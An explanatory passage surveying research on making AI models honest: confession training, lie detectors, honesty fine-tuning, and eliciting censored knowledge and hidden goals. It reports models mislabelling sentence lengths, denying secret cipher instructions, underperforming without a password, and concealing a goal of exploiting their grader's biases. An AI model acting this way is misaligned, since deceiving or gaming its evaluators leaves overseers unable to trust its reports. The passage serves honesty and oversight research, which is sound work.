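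It may be hard to build detectors that catch most lies in unfamiliar cases. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on lies that open-source models had produced themselves. On new kinds of cases, these detectors barely beat models that had only been told to look for lies, and larger models told to do this often did better than the detectors.

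In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose avoiding AI agents where possible and instead building Scientist AI, a system that does not pursue goals of its own. It could help researchers and act as a guardrail against agents that other people build.

A system with no goals has nothing to gain by lying, which removes one reason to distrust it. But Friedl and colleagues say their results still apply to systems such as Scientist AI. If such a system learns about faulty code from people's labels, it may learn to predict the labels rather than whether the code is faulty, and it needs no goal to do that. The vault's predictor can likewise predict the camera's pictures perfectly without having goals, and its owner will still have trouble finding out where the diamond is.

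### Rewarding a separate confession

A code reviewer that loses reward for every fault in its own work has an incentive to hide its faults. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove this incentive. After answering, the model is prompted to list the instructions it should have followed, assess whether it followed them, and mention anything it was unsure about. A separate judge scores this confession only for honesty, and nothing the model admits affects the reward for its main answer.

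In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever its length. Its confession stated that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way, then tested it on tasks designed to make it misbehave. On average, it broke instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That is a percentage of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong, so the share of its failures that it didn't confess was higher. If it misbehaved half the time, for example, it didn't confess to 8.8% of its failures. OpenAI attributes most of these omissions to confusion, which would mean the model was honest but mistaken about its own work.

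A judge grades confessions too, so a model could learn to write whatever gets a high grade, whether or not it is true. OpenAI hopes that telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a false story that holds together. To test this, its researchers used a weak model to grade both answers and confessions. As training went on, the weak model graded the main answers higher, but a stronger one graded them lower. The confessions became more accurate, until they reported nearly all the model's failures.

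This is encouraging evidence that honesty can be the easiest way to satisfy a fallible judge. OpenAI's training also used no labels showing whether the model had followed its instructions. But the researchers used a stronger judge in the test to find out what the model had done, and they would have no such judge for faults that nobody can see.

Honesty learned this way may also not last. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) reports that models' willingness to disclose failure is unstable under reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The study covers a controlled reporting task and does not show how common the problem is in deployed systems. Still, a developer who has trained a model to admit its failures would be wise to test it again after any further training.

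### Honesty learned on one subject and tested on another

Researchers need the right answers to score an honesty experiment, but they can keep those answers out of training to imitate trainers who don't have them.

In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained models to be honest in one set of situations and tested them in five others. In one training example, the model is told to play a car technician who minimises serious faults. A driver asks about a loud grinding noise when he brakes, and the model tells him that his brake pads are just wearing in. The driver then asks whether that was honest, and the model is trained to reproduce a full admission without excuses.

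This training raised the share of test cases in which the models were honest from an average of 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%. Training on unrelated material such as computer code had a clearly smaller effect, so the improvement was not simply due to the models losing the ability to lie.

One test resembled the case of an engineer who can't see a fault. The model followed secret instructions written in a cipher and denied having any. A person who couldn't read the cipher couldn't tell whether the denial was true, and the honesty training didn't cover this situation. With the best combination of training and prompting, the model was honest about its instructions in roughly 80% of cases.

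Even so, this test used models that lied under pressure or had learned to deny something, and none that had learned to copy an evaluator's mistakes. The deceptive instructions were also visible in the prompts of the training examples. A model could learn from these examples to admit whatever a reader of the conversation would discover, as an evaluation simulator would.

Researchers also need to show that a model knows what it is hiding. Cooney and colleagues found little evidence of this for most models with planted secrets. Wang and colleagues tested a model that did badly at mathematics unless the prompt contained a password. When they had it continue the conversation as the user, it pointed out an error after 77% of its wrong solutions, but also after 40% of its right ones. That likelihood ratio of 1.9 is weak evidence that the model recognised its mistakes, though other tests also suggested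 that it did.

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese models whose developers had trained them to censor political topics, instead of planting secrets in models themselves. Alibaba's Qwen3 models, for example, often say false things about the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer correctly, so they seem to have the information. The researchers asked 90 questions about censored topics and compared the replies with more than 1,500 facts from an uncensored model.

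Two of the methods that most reliably produced more truthful answers were honesty training on unrelated subjects and removing the usual chat format so that the model simply continued a piece of text. No method eliminated the falsehoods. The researchers could check these answers too, but the training hadn't used them, and nobody had designed the models' dishonesty for an experiment.

Hidden goals are harder to draw out. Wang and colleagues tested a model that researchers in an earlier study had trained to exploit the biases of the system that graded it, and to conceal this. For instance, it added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. After honesty training, the model revealed its goal in 36% of cases, compared with 10% for prompting alone. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) found in *Spilling the Beans* that models which had learned to admit simple factual errors were also more likely to confess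 to hidden goals, even under pressure to conceal them.

Some researchers propose keeping the honest reporter separate from the model that does the task. In *Split Personality Training* (2026), honesty training changes only an add-on set of weights, which is switched off while the main model answers, so the training can't make the main model worse at its job. Wang and colleagues tried a looser separation, with a special format reserved for honest answers. This worked no better than ordinary honesty training, and the model still sometimes lied in the honest format.

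Like incriminating reasoning, a confession is much more informative than its absence, because a model that reveals its goal in 36% of cases conceals it in the rest. A confession also gives the developer something to check, such as how often the model puts chocolate in its recipes.
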